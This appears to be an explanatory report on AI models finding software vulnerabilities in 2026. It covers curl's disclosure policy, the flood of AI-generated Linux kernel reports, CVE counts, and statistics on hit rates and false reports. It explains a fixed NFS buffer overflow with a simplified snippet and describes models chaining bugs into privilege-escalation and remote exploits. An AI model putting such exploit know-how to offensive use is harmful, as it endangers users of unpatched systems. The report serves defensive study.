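Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, on the same GitHub page as ordinary bugs, while more serious ones stay private. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Stenberg had noticed that whenever curl announced a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately used their models to look for similar mistakes nearby. The new policy lets them do this before the release. It also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users can install the fix, a risk that Stenberg accepts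 for minor flaws.

### Mostly not memory errors

Two projects used AI in 2026 to rewrite curl in Rust, a memory-safe language. In response, Stenberg reviewed the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed that year and found that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17%. The other 67 were mistakes that a programmer can make in any language.

Many of these involve sending correct data to the wrong place. In one case from curl's vulnerability data, a program logs in to one server and then uses the same handle to contact another. libcurl wrongly sends the second server the login header meant for the first.

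Another flaw, CVE-2026-8924, involved cookies, small pieces of data that websites store with a client. A site at `example.co.uk` may set a cookie for its own address but not for all of `co.uk`, because unrelated sites would then receive it. libcurl enforces this rule using a public list of shared endings. If the address ended in a dot, as in `example.co.uk.`, libcurl failed to recognise the ending and accepted the cookie. Neither flaw involves a memory error.

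Memory errors made up a somewhat larger share of curl's older CVEs. The Mythos report put about 47 of the first 188, or a quarter, into its two classes of memory error. A model made this rough count and did not place every CVE in a class. The lower share in 2026 could mean that fuzzing and safer coding had already removed many of the memory errors, or that AI tools are better than earlier tools at finding other mistakes.

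Counting all vulnerabilities equally also understates the importance of memory errors. The use-after-free that Tong reported was the only high-severity vulnerability across the year's four releases from April to October, and Stenberg says a memory-safe language would probably have prevented it.

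## The Linux kernel in 2026: thousands of fixes and the people who review them

In late October 2026, the Linux kernel's source contained about 31.4 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). That is more than 170 times the size of curl. In 2025, AI systems found only isolated bugs in the kernel, such as the ksmbd bug that o3 described. During 2026 they began finding bugs constantly, and there were too few people to check them.

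### A refusal too long for its buffer

Early in the year, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told a security conference that he had used Claude to find several serious bugs in the Linux kernel. One was in the kernel's server for NFS, the file-sharing protocol also involved in the FreeBSD case, but the two bugs were different mistakes in separate code.

An NFS client can lock a file so that others don't change it at the same time. The request includes a name for the lock's owner, which may be up to 1,024 bytes long. If a second client then asks for the same lock, the server refuses and includes the current owner's name in its reply. The server also keeps a copy of its latest reply in case it has to send it again. Simplified, and with plainer names, it did this:

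```c
char saved_reply[112];
/* after preparing a reply: */
memcpy(saved_reply, reply, reply_length);
```

A refusal consists of 32 bytes of fixed information plus the owner's name, so it fits in the block only if the name has at most 80 bytes. With the longest permitted name, the refusal is 1,056 bytes long, and the server writes 944 bytes past the end of the block, with values set by whoever chose the name.

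*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) quotes the note that came with the original code in September 2003. The programmer had picked 112 bytes because that was enough for the largest reply the server saved at the time, and he wrote that he would add lock replies "soon". The size was apparently large enough until the server began to save lock replies too.

Lynch doesn't discuss why fuzzers missed the bug, or how much anyone had fuzzed this server. KASAN, the kernel's memory sanitizer, would normally catch such a write. But to trigger the bug, a fuzzer would have to act as two clients, with one taking a lock under an unusually long name and the other then asking for the same lock. The server runs the same code when it refuses a lock held under a short name, so coverage feedback wouldn't guide the fuzzer towards longer names.

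Carlini used a simple script to run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on each of the kernel's source files in turn. He told the agent that it was taking part in a hacking competition, asked it to find a vulnerability, and gave it the file's name as a hint. Unlike the later searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, this one did not rank the files first.

The model was Opus 4.6, then less than two months old. Carlini also tried two models that were six and eight months old, and they found only a small fraction of the same bugs. This suggests that the model mattered more than the script.

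Lynch could trace five kernel bugs that Carlini had fixed or reported. Two were in ksmbd, where people and fuzzers had already found dozens of bugs. Carlini said he had several hundred more crashes that he had not had time to check, and he refused to send the maintainers "potential slop". The five are therefore a selection, and it is unknown how many of the other crashes were real, distinct or important.

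### Remote bugs that the model could not exploit

Lynch and InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) both call the NFS bug remotely exploitable. Lynch explains how a client can cause the overwrite but doesn't describe a complete attack that uses it. The difference between causing an overwrite and completing an attack is important in Linux, as Anthropic's next model showed.

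Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Mythos Preview had found a number of kernel bugs that let an attacker write outside a block of memory, and that many could be triggered over a network. But after several thousand scans, the model had been unable to exploit any of them remotely, which the researchers attribute to the kernel's layered defences. One defence places the kernel's code and data at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what is stored there and usually needs a second bug that reveals an address. The model did write several exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it did this by combining two to four bugs.

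By comparison, the same model took over FreeBSD's NFS server remotely. FreeBSD doesn't randomize the kernel's location, and the faulty function lacked another common protection. Hardening evidently made a difference, although the bugs were different too. But this result is for one model in the spring of 2026. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because a model doesn't tire.

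The model also found a place where the kernel deliberately reveals one of its own addresses to ordinary programs. This defeats address randomization, and KASAN doesn't report it because there is no memory error.

### Several reports a day

The kernel has a private mailing list for security reports, where a small team helps check each report and passes it to the right maintainer. According to figures Willison quotes from Willy Tarreau, who works on the list, five to ten reports arrived each day in early 2026, and most were correct. About two years earlier, that many had arrived every two to four weeks. Tarreau also said that the list had never received duplicate reports before but now got them daily, often because two people had found the same bug with similar tools.

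In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, wrote that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". His complaint, which GamingOnLinux (2026) reprinted, was mainly about duplicate reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes him as saying that people spent all their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had already fixed the bug. The security team had found that several researchers often reported the same bug on the same day.

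Duplicate reports also weaken the case for secrecy. A private list gives developers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but that helps little if anyone with the same tool can find the flaw. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, already made an exception for such flaws. Reporters should normally keep a flaw off public lists, unless anyone could find it with a widely available scanner.

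That month Tarreau also proposed a new documentation section on the responsible use of AI, in *clarify requirements for AI-assisted reports*. People who send reports now have to confirm that they can reproduce the bug and test any fix they propose, and they must not present a model's guess about the danger as fact.

Tarreau stated that most reports were correct, but a correct report may not describe a vulnerability. The Linux kernel documentation states that most of the bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs that the reporters mistook for security problems. Similarly, most reports in curl's November batch described real problems, but few described vulnerabilities. Tarreau gives no confirmation rate, so the number of vulnerabilities among the five to ten reports a day is unknown.

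Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and belongs to its security team, has tested the tools himself. In a March interview quoted by PC Gamer, he said a crude prompt had given him 60 problems with a fix for each. About two-thirds of the fixes were right, and he said the wrong ones still pointed to a fairly real problem. His later slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), state that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't show that the models improved. At either error rate, a maintainer has to read a model's patch before accepting it.

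### What the CVE count measures

In late August, Kroah-Hartman posted a graph of the number of CVEs that each kernel release had fixed. A new release comes out every two months or so, and 7.0 followed 6.19 without any special break in development. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) gives the approximate values:

| Releases | CVEs fixed in each |
|---|---|
| 6.9 to 6.19 | About 500 on average |
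| 7.0 onwards | More than 1,000 |
| 7.2 | More than 1,500 |

If the trend continued, 7.3 would pass 2,000. The graph counts the bugs that developers fixed during each cycle, whenever the bugs first appeared, so it does not show that newer kernels are worse. In the replies to his post, Kroah-Hartman, writing as gregkh, said that more CVEs originated in 5.15 than in any other release, though he didn't know why. That release introduced ksmbd, but this is only one of its many parts.

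It also isn't a count of serious vulnerabilities. The kernel project has assigned its own CVEs since 2024, and it does so very liberally because almost any kernel bug might affect security on some machine. On 19 and 20 July the project published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours, clearly because it was working through a backlog of paperwork, not finding bugs at that rate. When some readers of a security mailing list objected, Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but has no part in assigning the CVEs, defended the policy in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*. He explained that the developers presume a bug is a vulnerability unless they are certain it isn't, because the same kernel runs on watches, televisions and supercomputers, and they can't know each system's circumstances.

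Peter Gutmann complained that users can't tell whether a CVE matters without analysing every one. Wheeler thought this supported the policy, since the kernel's developers are even less able to tell. But Wheeler doesn't show who should do the analysis, so it remains undone. TechSpot reports that the vast majority of the CVEs are either low priority or in obsolete drivers and features, which most machines never load.

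The kernel's CVE policy is the opposite of curl's, where Stenberg sets a high bar. Many of the kernel's CVEs would probably count as ordinary bugs under his rules, so the two projects' totals can't be compared.

Wheeler's better argument is that AI is becoming good at turning minor bugs into vulnerabilities. An experiment by Carlini and colleagues supports him. They gave Mythos Preview 100 known memory errors in the kernel from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of those, so at least a fifth of the sample was exploitable by somebody with an account on a suitably configured machine. The share among all kernel CVEs is presumably lower, because the sample included only memory errors. Syzkaller had found one of the bugs and labelled it an out-of-bounds read, because KASAN reports only the first bad access. The kernel then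 wrote to the same wrong place, which is more dangerous than reading from it.

It is also uncertain how many of the CVEs came from AI. Kroah-Hartman joked that it was as if some random tools had improved in recent months. The timing is consistent with AI playing a part, since the jump began with 7.0. LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) reported that Torvalds was already attributing the extra patches in 7.0 and 7.1 "probably" to AI tools. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reported that in August he again attributed the number of fixes to AI reviews.

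If older methods still found about 500 bugs per release, AI would account for roughly two-thirds of the 1,500 in version 7.2. This rough estimate agrees with TechSpot's statement that AI tools caught most of the recent bugs, but the baseline is a guess because people may have stopped using some older methods or may have searched harder.

CVE entries rarely show whether AI found a bug. In *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз*, unclestephen (2026) lists four for an Intel graphics driver that credit "AI-assisted static analysis", with confirmation by Intel's security staff. When Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for the size of a test version in September, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether he was right. Even if developers used the tag consistently, some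 doubt would remain about which bugs AI found, because a person may write the fix for a bug that a model found, or the reverse.

### Too many patches to review

In the abstract of a July keynote, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that the kernel's networking code was "taking the brunt" of a flood of supposed security reports. The next month, Jakub Kicinski, one of the networking maintainers, reported that for version 7.3 he and Paolo Abeni had handled 632 patches in the branch for urgent fixes and 648 in the branch for new development. He estimated that AI had prompted a third to a half of the development patches, or roughly 215 to 325, and that these were low-priority fixes, tidying and clarifications. He summarized the situation as "We are completely overwhelmed", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*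 (2026).

A low-priority patch can take as long to review as an important one. The reviewer has to understand the old code, decide whether the problem can occur and make sure the change doesn't break anything else. With a model, writing the patch takes much less work, but reviewing it does not.

The networking maintainers responded by using models themselves. With funding from Meta, they run patches through several leading models before a person reads them. This removes some of the hallucinated problems but can't replace human review. Kroah-Hartman was stricter about the staging area, which holds drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's standards. He stopped accepting patches generated by language models, except for real security fixes that the sender had tested on actual hardware. He estimated that at least a third of what even the newest models produced there was completely wrong or harmful.

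The security team has also changed its procedures, according to Kroah-Hartman's slides. It has begun to document the kernel's threat model so that reporters can tell what counts as a vulnerability. It requires reporters to copy in the maintainers of the affected code and asks for a draft fix with each report. It also has funding for a full-time developer to help with the list. The first three measures shift part of the triage to the reporter, much as SQLite did by requiring a test case.

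Maintainers also deleted a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, a digital telephone system. Together, these had accounted for dozens of CVEs. In version 7.3 they removed support for a Unix file system from the 1990s, whose maintainer remarked that the code now mostly served as fodder for automated bug checkers. Deleting code removes its undiscovered bugs as well as the known ones, and takes much less effort than repairing it, provided that hardly anyone still uses it.

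The review load had still not eased for some maintainers by November. Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, announced that he would review patches only in the areas he maintains, because AI-generated patch series left him no time for others. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that he told The Register AI-generated work had grown from something he saw once a week to half of what he saw in review. The kernel lost some of his expertise as a result, a loss that CVE counts don't include.

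### Getting the fixes to users

Most machines get their kernel from a Linux distribution such as Ubuntu, which has to pass each fix on to its users. In September, Ubuntu's publisher, Canonical, announced that it would release kernel updates every two weeks. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical attributes the backlog to both AI-driven discovery and the kernel project's liberal CVE policy. Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where there is one, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

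Part of this effort is therefore a response to CVE numbering and not to any new danger. Many customers and regulators require companies to deal with every listed CVE, so even a trivial one creates work. But there are good reasons to hurry. Kroah-Hartman's slides put the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, five days in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. A negative figure would mean that attacks typically begin before the fix is available. The slides give no source for these numbers. If the 2026 figure is right, faster updates can shorten such attacks but not prevent them.

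Older kernels are a bigger problem. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn’t, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) found that developers fix newer kernels sooner, while older ones keep unresolved CVEs. A CVE's severity score made no such difference. Gutmann mentioned a product still on sale with a kernel from the 4.9 series, which dates from 2016. Wheeler answered that any system that can't be updated is insecure, and that new European rules will forbid companies from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. He is right about the principle, but a device that never receives updates gains nothing from a better search for bugs, and it becomes less safe if attackers read the published fixes.

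### Has the flood peaked?

After each release, Torvalds accepts new code for about two weeks, the "merge window", and then publishes weekly test versions that consist mostly of fixes. In early November he wrote that the second test version of 7.4 was large partly because of "various AI fixes". He also wrote hopefully about BPF, the part of the kernel that lets programs run inside it under strict limits. Its lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told him that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which Torvalds said sounded "lovely if true". He thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that this might be starting to change.

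The Register reported on 9 November that the worst might be over. The next day, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) said in its headline that BPF had more AI-written fixes than bug reports. This goes further than the Torvalds quote in The Register, which compares all fixes with new reports and doesn't mention who wrote the fixes. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) also took the announcement as a sign of progress.

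Even if Starovoitov is right, reports may not have slowed down. Suppose that 100 new reports arrive each week and that maintainers, with help from AI, go from fixing 80 a week to fixing 110. The backlog then shrinks even though reports arrive as fast as before, so its size is little help in estimating how many bugs remain.

The merge window for 7.4 brought in 19,671 changes, the most on record, but this is weak evidence that the load on reviewers was easing. The changes include new features, and a large number of fixes could equally come from a rising number of reports or from people working through old ones. Stoakes's decision in the same week is clearer evidence that reviewers were still overloaded, at least in his area.

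New models could also restart the flow of reports. TechSpot reported in September that GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that anyone can download, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the kernel, but it gave no separate figure for the kernel. Reports to SQLite had apparently eased by August, but in October Firefox and curl each issued a release with more security fixes than the one before. Kroah-Hartman ended his slides by predicting "a rough 18 months".

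The best evidence of a peak would be a fall in the number of distinct new bugs reported each week while the amount of searching stayed roughly constant. Tarreau's figures from the spring come closest to such a count, but they include duplicates, and Torvalds gave no newer figures in November.

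## Hit rates over repeated runs and the cost of false reports

Kernel maintainers see only the reports that people send them. They don't see how many times someone ran a model to get each report, or how many wrong answers that person threw away first. Without these two numbers, it is hard to judge a model's ability from a bug it found. The numbers also determine how much computing a search takes and how much time experts spend on wrong answers.

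### How many runs a bug takes

Suppose that one run finds a particular bug with probability p. It then misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Heelan's first ksmbd experiment, o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, there is a 43% chance that ten runs would all miss the bug, and a searcher needs 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. At the 1% rate that Heelan measured with the larger input, the searcher needs 299 runs.

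| Hit rate of one run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 8% | 9 | 36 |
| 3% | 23 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

These numbers are imprecise because a hundred runs is a small sample. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so the number of runs needed could be from 19 to 74. One success in 100 is compatible with a rate of about 0.2% to 5%, so the number needed could be from 59 to roughly 1,500. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the bug in 100 runs, but its true rate could still be about 3%.

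The formula also assumes that every run repeats the same search. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD started from different files, so only those that started from the right file had much chance of finding the TCP bug.

### Why later runs add less

Some bugs are much easier for a model to find than others, and the easy ones turn up first. If a program has ten bugs that each have a 50% chance of being found in a run, ten with an 8% chance and ten with a 1% chance, the first run finds about six bugs on average. The next nine runs add about 1.2 new bugs each, and the 90 after that add about one new bug every nine runs.

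In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel bugs and succeeded with 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. Together, the two runs reproduced 63 different bugs. A third attempt at the rest added one more, and further attempts added none. If every bug had been equally hard, two runs would have reproduced about 79 and three about 90. For this agent, most of the bugs were evidently either fairly easy or close to impossible.

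Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, saw a more gradual decline. Their system, built at IBM, uses rules derived from old CVEs to mark suspicious places in a program, and a model then judges each place. They had GPT-5 mini, a small model, judge the same 8,115 places in Pillow, an image library, ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 problems, but not always the same ones. The ten runs reported 243 different problems, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. If all 243 had been equally likely to appear, only about one would have appeared in all ten runs. On average, three runs found 76% of the 243, and five runs found 86%. Nobody confirmed that these problems were real, so the experiment measures how consistent the model's judgements are, not how many bugs it finds.

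Hit rates vary with the type of bug. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex agent on known bugs in C and C++ programs. It found 68% of the memory leaks but 40% of the use-after-frees. The bugs it missed also tended to be in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both Codex and Claude Code missed a leak because they overlooked a function that the project uses to allocate memory. When the researchers gave the agents a list of such functions, Codex found 90% of the leaks, and Claude Code's share rose from 80% to 96%.

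That improvement came from better information, which more runs can't provide. In the Pillow experiment, Wu and colleagues searched a version with 21 vulnerabilities that developers later fixed. The rules and filters passed only five of them to the model. Ten runs found four of those five, but no number of runs would have found the other 16.

Trying a different search may therefore be more useful than repeating the same one. Wu and colleagues at IBM compared five set-ups on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, in which 64 vulnerabilities have since become public. The best set-up found 33, and the other four found ten that it missed. The best set-up was the researchers' own, so its first place deserves some caution, but the set-ups found different bugs regardless of how they ranked.

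### Known and unknown bugs

Measuring a hit rate requires a bug that somebody has already found, and such bugs are probably easier to find than the ones still hidden. A known bug may also be described in the model's training data, or the model may look it up. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had to forbid web browsing in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* because some agents had found the published vulnerability reports during trial runs.

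The researcher also knows where the bug is, which can affect what code the model sees. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep measured how much this matters. It gave five models the file containing the OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found, eight times each, and asked them to find the vulnerability. None of the 40 attempts gave a fully correct answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed the bug all eight times. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the bug's three components every time. With the full file containing the FreeBSD bug, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 mostly missed it, and Opus 4.6 usually named the right function only after reporting a different bug. Given the function alone, all three identified the bug in every attempt.

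Yet Opus 4.6 reproduced the same OpenBSD bug in all three of Vidoc's runs. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the underlying success rate were the same in both tests, even with so few runs. The difference presumably comes from the prompts, the tools and the way each company divided up the code. A hit rate therefore depends on the whole set-up and can't be predicted from the model alone.

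In one respect, tests on known bugs make a search look worse than it is, because a person looking for new vulnerabilities doesn't need to find any particular one. If a program contains 50 bugs and a run has a 1% chance of finding each, the run has about a 39% chance of finding at least one. Something similar happened in Heelan's second experiment, where o3 nearly always missed the bug he was testing for but reported another.

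### Twelve and a half hours for one bug

Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio of that experiment at about 1 to 50. If an expert has to read 50 reports for each real bug and spends 15 minutes on each, finding one bug takes 12.5 hours, nearly all of it spent on wrong reports. Fifteen minutes may well be too little, since curl's security team needed several hours for the five claims from the Mythos scan.

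Repeated runs make the problem worse because new finds level off while false reports keep accumulating. In Heelan's first experiment, o3 made 28 false reports in 100 runs. At the rates in that experiment, 36 runs would give a 95% chance of finding the Kerberos bug and produce about ten false reports. Continuing to 300 runs would raise the false reports to 84 for the same bug.

One way to filter out false reports is to trust only what the model reports repeatedly. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each, and compared the findings with those of a conventional static analyser sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the 158 findings that matched the analyser's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 22 appeared in all five runs and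 80 appeared only once.

But a report can be wrong even when every run produces it. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, although the function only writes the query to a log and returns an empty list. In another application, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk's analyser had missed, and this one is probably real.

Accepting only bugs that are reported in more than one run also discards the difficult ones. If each run has an 8% chance of finding a bug, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it at least once but only a 19% chance of finding it at least twice. Under such a rule, Heelan would probably have discarded o3's report of the logoff bug.

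In *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher who writes as clearbluejar describes running AISLE's nano-analyzer with two small open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. At first both models seemed to miss the NFS bug. A second attempt found it, but the scanner let through so many false positives that the real bug was hard to find among them.

### What a crash oracle saves

Now suppose that each of the 50 reports must include an input that triggers the bug, and that a computer runs every input with AddressSanitizer on. If all 49 wrong reports fail this test, the expert reads one report and spends 15 minutes instead of 12.5 hours. In practice, some wrong reports will pass, for example because the test program misuses an internal function. If five pass, the expert reads six reports in an hour and a half.

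The test also rejects some real bugs, because the model may describe a bug correctly but fail to trigger it. If it can trigger only half of the real bugs, the searcher needs 100 reports to get one confirmed bug. If the same share of wrong reports gets through, the expert would read about 11 of the 100, which takes two and three-quarter hours. This still saves a lot of time, but nobody looks at the second real bug among those 100 reports.

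For memory errors, the results can be very good. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not yet encountered a false positive in FFmpeg, and they credited AddressSanitizer. The IBM system shows what happens with a wider range of bugs. Wu and colleagues tried to test 2,125 of its findings from 14 projects by running the code:

| Result of the test | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A crash, a sanitizer report or another visible sign of the bug | 644 | 30% |
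| Rejected as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 | 52% |
| Still plausible, but with no visible sign | 382 | 18% |

The system rejected more than half of the findings without taking up a maintainer's time. But a person would have to examine the 382 in the last row, and another 808 findings were still waiting for a test.

Running the program also helps a model find the right answer. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures how well agents can construct inputs for a program from its source code. Across seven configurations of Claude Code, the average success rate was 19.3% when the agents couldn't see the results of their attempts and 36.4% when they could.

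A crash oracle can't confirm bugs that don't cause a crash. OpenSSL's OCB function left the end of a message unencrypted without misusing any memory, so a team that used AddressSanitizer to filter reports would have rejected a correct report of that bug along with the false ones. A team that reports only crashes can be right in almost every report and still miss most of the kinds of mistake that curl's developers fixed in 2026.

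Other flaws need different tests. To detect a command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a system command, a tester can check whether a harmless marker reaches the command. Someone who knows what the program should do has to design each test.

No oracle can decide whether a bug matters. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that all 45 vulnerability reports curl received in November included a way to reproduce the problem. The maintainers still classed 36 as ordinary bugs and five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. At 15 minutes each, the 45 reports would have taken more than 11 hours to read.

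Models also tend to exaggerate the danger of real vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* compares Mythos Preview's severity ratings for 27 published CVEs with those of independent scorers and maintainers. The model rated 13 too high and one too low. Only one of the eight it rated critical kept that rating. For example, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers rated it low because exploiting it requires a privileged internal credential.

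### The cases side by side

The table below collects the main cases. Its last column shows whether the searchers could automatically confirm a bug by running the program.

| System, target and date | Runs or reports | Confirmed findings | Who judged | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, October 2024 | Not published | 1 new memory error | SQLite's developers | Yes, a failed assertion |
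| o3 on 3,300 lines of ksmbd, 2025 | 100 runs | Known bug in 8 runs | Heelan | No |
| o3 on 12,000 lines of ksmbd, 2025 | 100 runs | Known bug in 1 run, plus 1 new bug | Heelan and ksmbd's maintainer | No |
| Slice with GPT-5 on ksmbd, August 2025 | 10 runs | Known bug in 10 runs | noperator | No |
| AISLE on OpenSSL, August 2025 to January 2026 | Not published | 15 CVEs | OpenSSL's developers | Unclear |
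| Opus 4.6 on Firefox, early 2026 | 112 reports | 22 vulnerabilities, 90 ordinary bugs | Mozilla | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 on the Linux kernel, early 2026 | Not published | At least 5 bugs fixed or reported | Carlini and kernel maintainers | Probably |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, spring 2026 | About 1,000 runs | TCP bug, plus several dozen other findings | Anthropic; OpenBSD fixed the TCP bug | Yes |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, spring 2026 | Several hundred runs | 3 fixed by April, others pending | FFmpeg's developers | Yes |
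| Mythos Preview on Firefox, April 2026 | Not published | 271 vulnerabilities | Mozilla | Yes |
| Mythos Preview at Cloudflare, spring 2026 | Not published | 2,000 bugs | Cloudflare | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May 2026 | 1 scan, 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability | curl's maintainers | For some findings |
| OSS-Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 reports | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs | curl's maintainers | Yes |
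| Claude models on open-source projects, to 2 November 2026 | 6,376 reviewed reports | 6,009 real bugs | Security firms working for Anthropic | Firms reproduced each bug |

These figures shouldn't be used to rank the systems, because Heelan counted runs that found one known bug, while curl's maintainers counted reports that they accepted as vulnerabilities. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The number of reports also depends on how many the searchers discarded before sending any, and most searchers haven't published that number.

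The judges also used different standards. Anthropic's outside firms also count bugs that maintainers decline to fix. By a similar standard, OSS-Scanner's success rate on curl would be 91% instead of 11%. Cloudflare judged the bugs in its own software. Anthropic says Cloudflare considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no figure.

Some of the samples are also tiny. The Mythos scan of curl had one success in five claims, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%, so it doesn't show that the scan was more accurate than OSS-Scanner.

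### How far newer models have moved both rates

Controlled studies avoid some of these problems because they give several systems the same task. In 2025, Semgrep tested Claude Code and Codex on 11 Python web applications. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* states that 14% of Claude Code's reports and 18% of Codex's were correct. On one application, three identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

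Li and colleagues tested newer versions of the same two agents on 24 open-source projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. In C and C++ code, 2 of the 22 warnings from Codex, running GPT-5.4, were false. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, gave 54 warnings, of which 40 were false, often because it reported suspicious code before checking whether the harmful sequence of events could happen. In a separate test on 110 known bugs, the two agents found nearly the same number, 66 and 65, so they differed mainly in how much work their false warnings made for the reader.

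Codex's result is uncertain because it rests on only 22 warnings, so the true share of false ones could be between about 3% and 28%. The researchers also used Codex to label the warnings as true or false, including its own. They checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94%, but a model that makes a mistake when reporting a bug might repeat it when judging the report. In Java code, about a third of Codex's warnings were false.

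A newer model doesn't help much if the scaffold is poor. When RepoAudit, an older bug-finding tool, was run on C and C++ projects, about 93% of its warnings were false with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 95% with GPT-5.4. A more expensive configuration doesn't always give better results either. Tal and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting reported 71% of the expected flaws, compared with 68% for Opus 4.6 at medium effort. But Opus 4.7 also produced 36 distinct reports outside the expected set, compared with 5, and cost nearly six times as much.

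A small model was nearly as good as a large one at the narrow task of judging one suspicious place at a time. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini on Pillow covered at least 97% of what each of three larger OpenAI models reported. One run of GPT-5 mini cost about $161 and one run of GPT-5.5 about $900, so five runs of the small model cost less than one run of the large one.

Hit rates have risen, though by how much is unclear. In Heelan's test, they rose from 0 to 3 to 8 in 100 runs across three models released within about a year. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the number of mild crashes a little more than doubled with Mythos Preview.

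Results in 2026 still varied from run to run. Neef and colleagues tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability, and ran each of five prompts three times per model and plugin. Opus 4.6 had the highest hit rate, 63%, but for a quarter of the plugin and prompt combinations it found the bug in only some of its attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 was more consistent, with the same result all three times for 95% of combinations, partly because it consistently missed some bugs. The six models made 90 attempts on one of the plugins and never found its vulnerability.

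The security company Tenable had a similar experience with a stronger model. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity ratings from run to run. None of these studies covers the models released in the autumn of 2026, which may be more accurate and more consistent.

### Searches that found nothing

The formula for repeated runs also applies to repeated campaigns. Suppose 50 teams each search a different program, and each has a 5% chance of finding something impressive. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. If only the successful team writes about its work, readers see a method that worked on its first try.

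Researchers seldom report failed campaigns, or even the failed runs within a successful one. Heelan reported how many of his runs failed, but Google did not for SQLite, nor did AISLE for OpenSSL.

Reports of failure often come from companies that stand to gain from them. AISLE advertises its system partly by pointing to Mythos Preview's poor result on curl. Semgrep and Snyk both sell conventional static analysis, and both concluded that language models work best when combined with it. That may be correct, and it agrees with the IBM results, but these companies had little incentive to look for evidence against it.

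Selection can also distort figures from a single campaign. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 17% of them and found that 94.2% of those were real. The reviewed candidates were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the bugs that seem most serious, so the rate among the rest could be higher or lower. The security company Echo raised the same problem with the figures from 22 May, when the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates. According to Help Net Security, Echo warned that the success rate might reflect only the best candidates.

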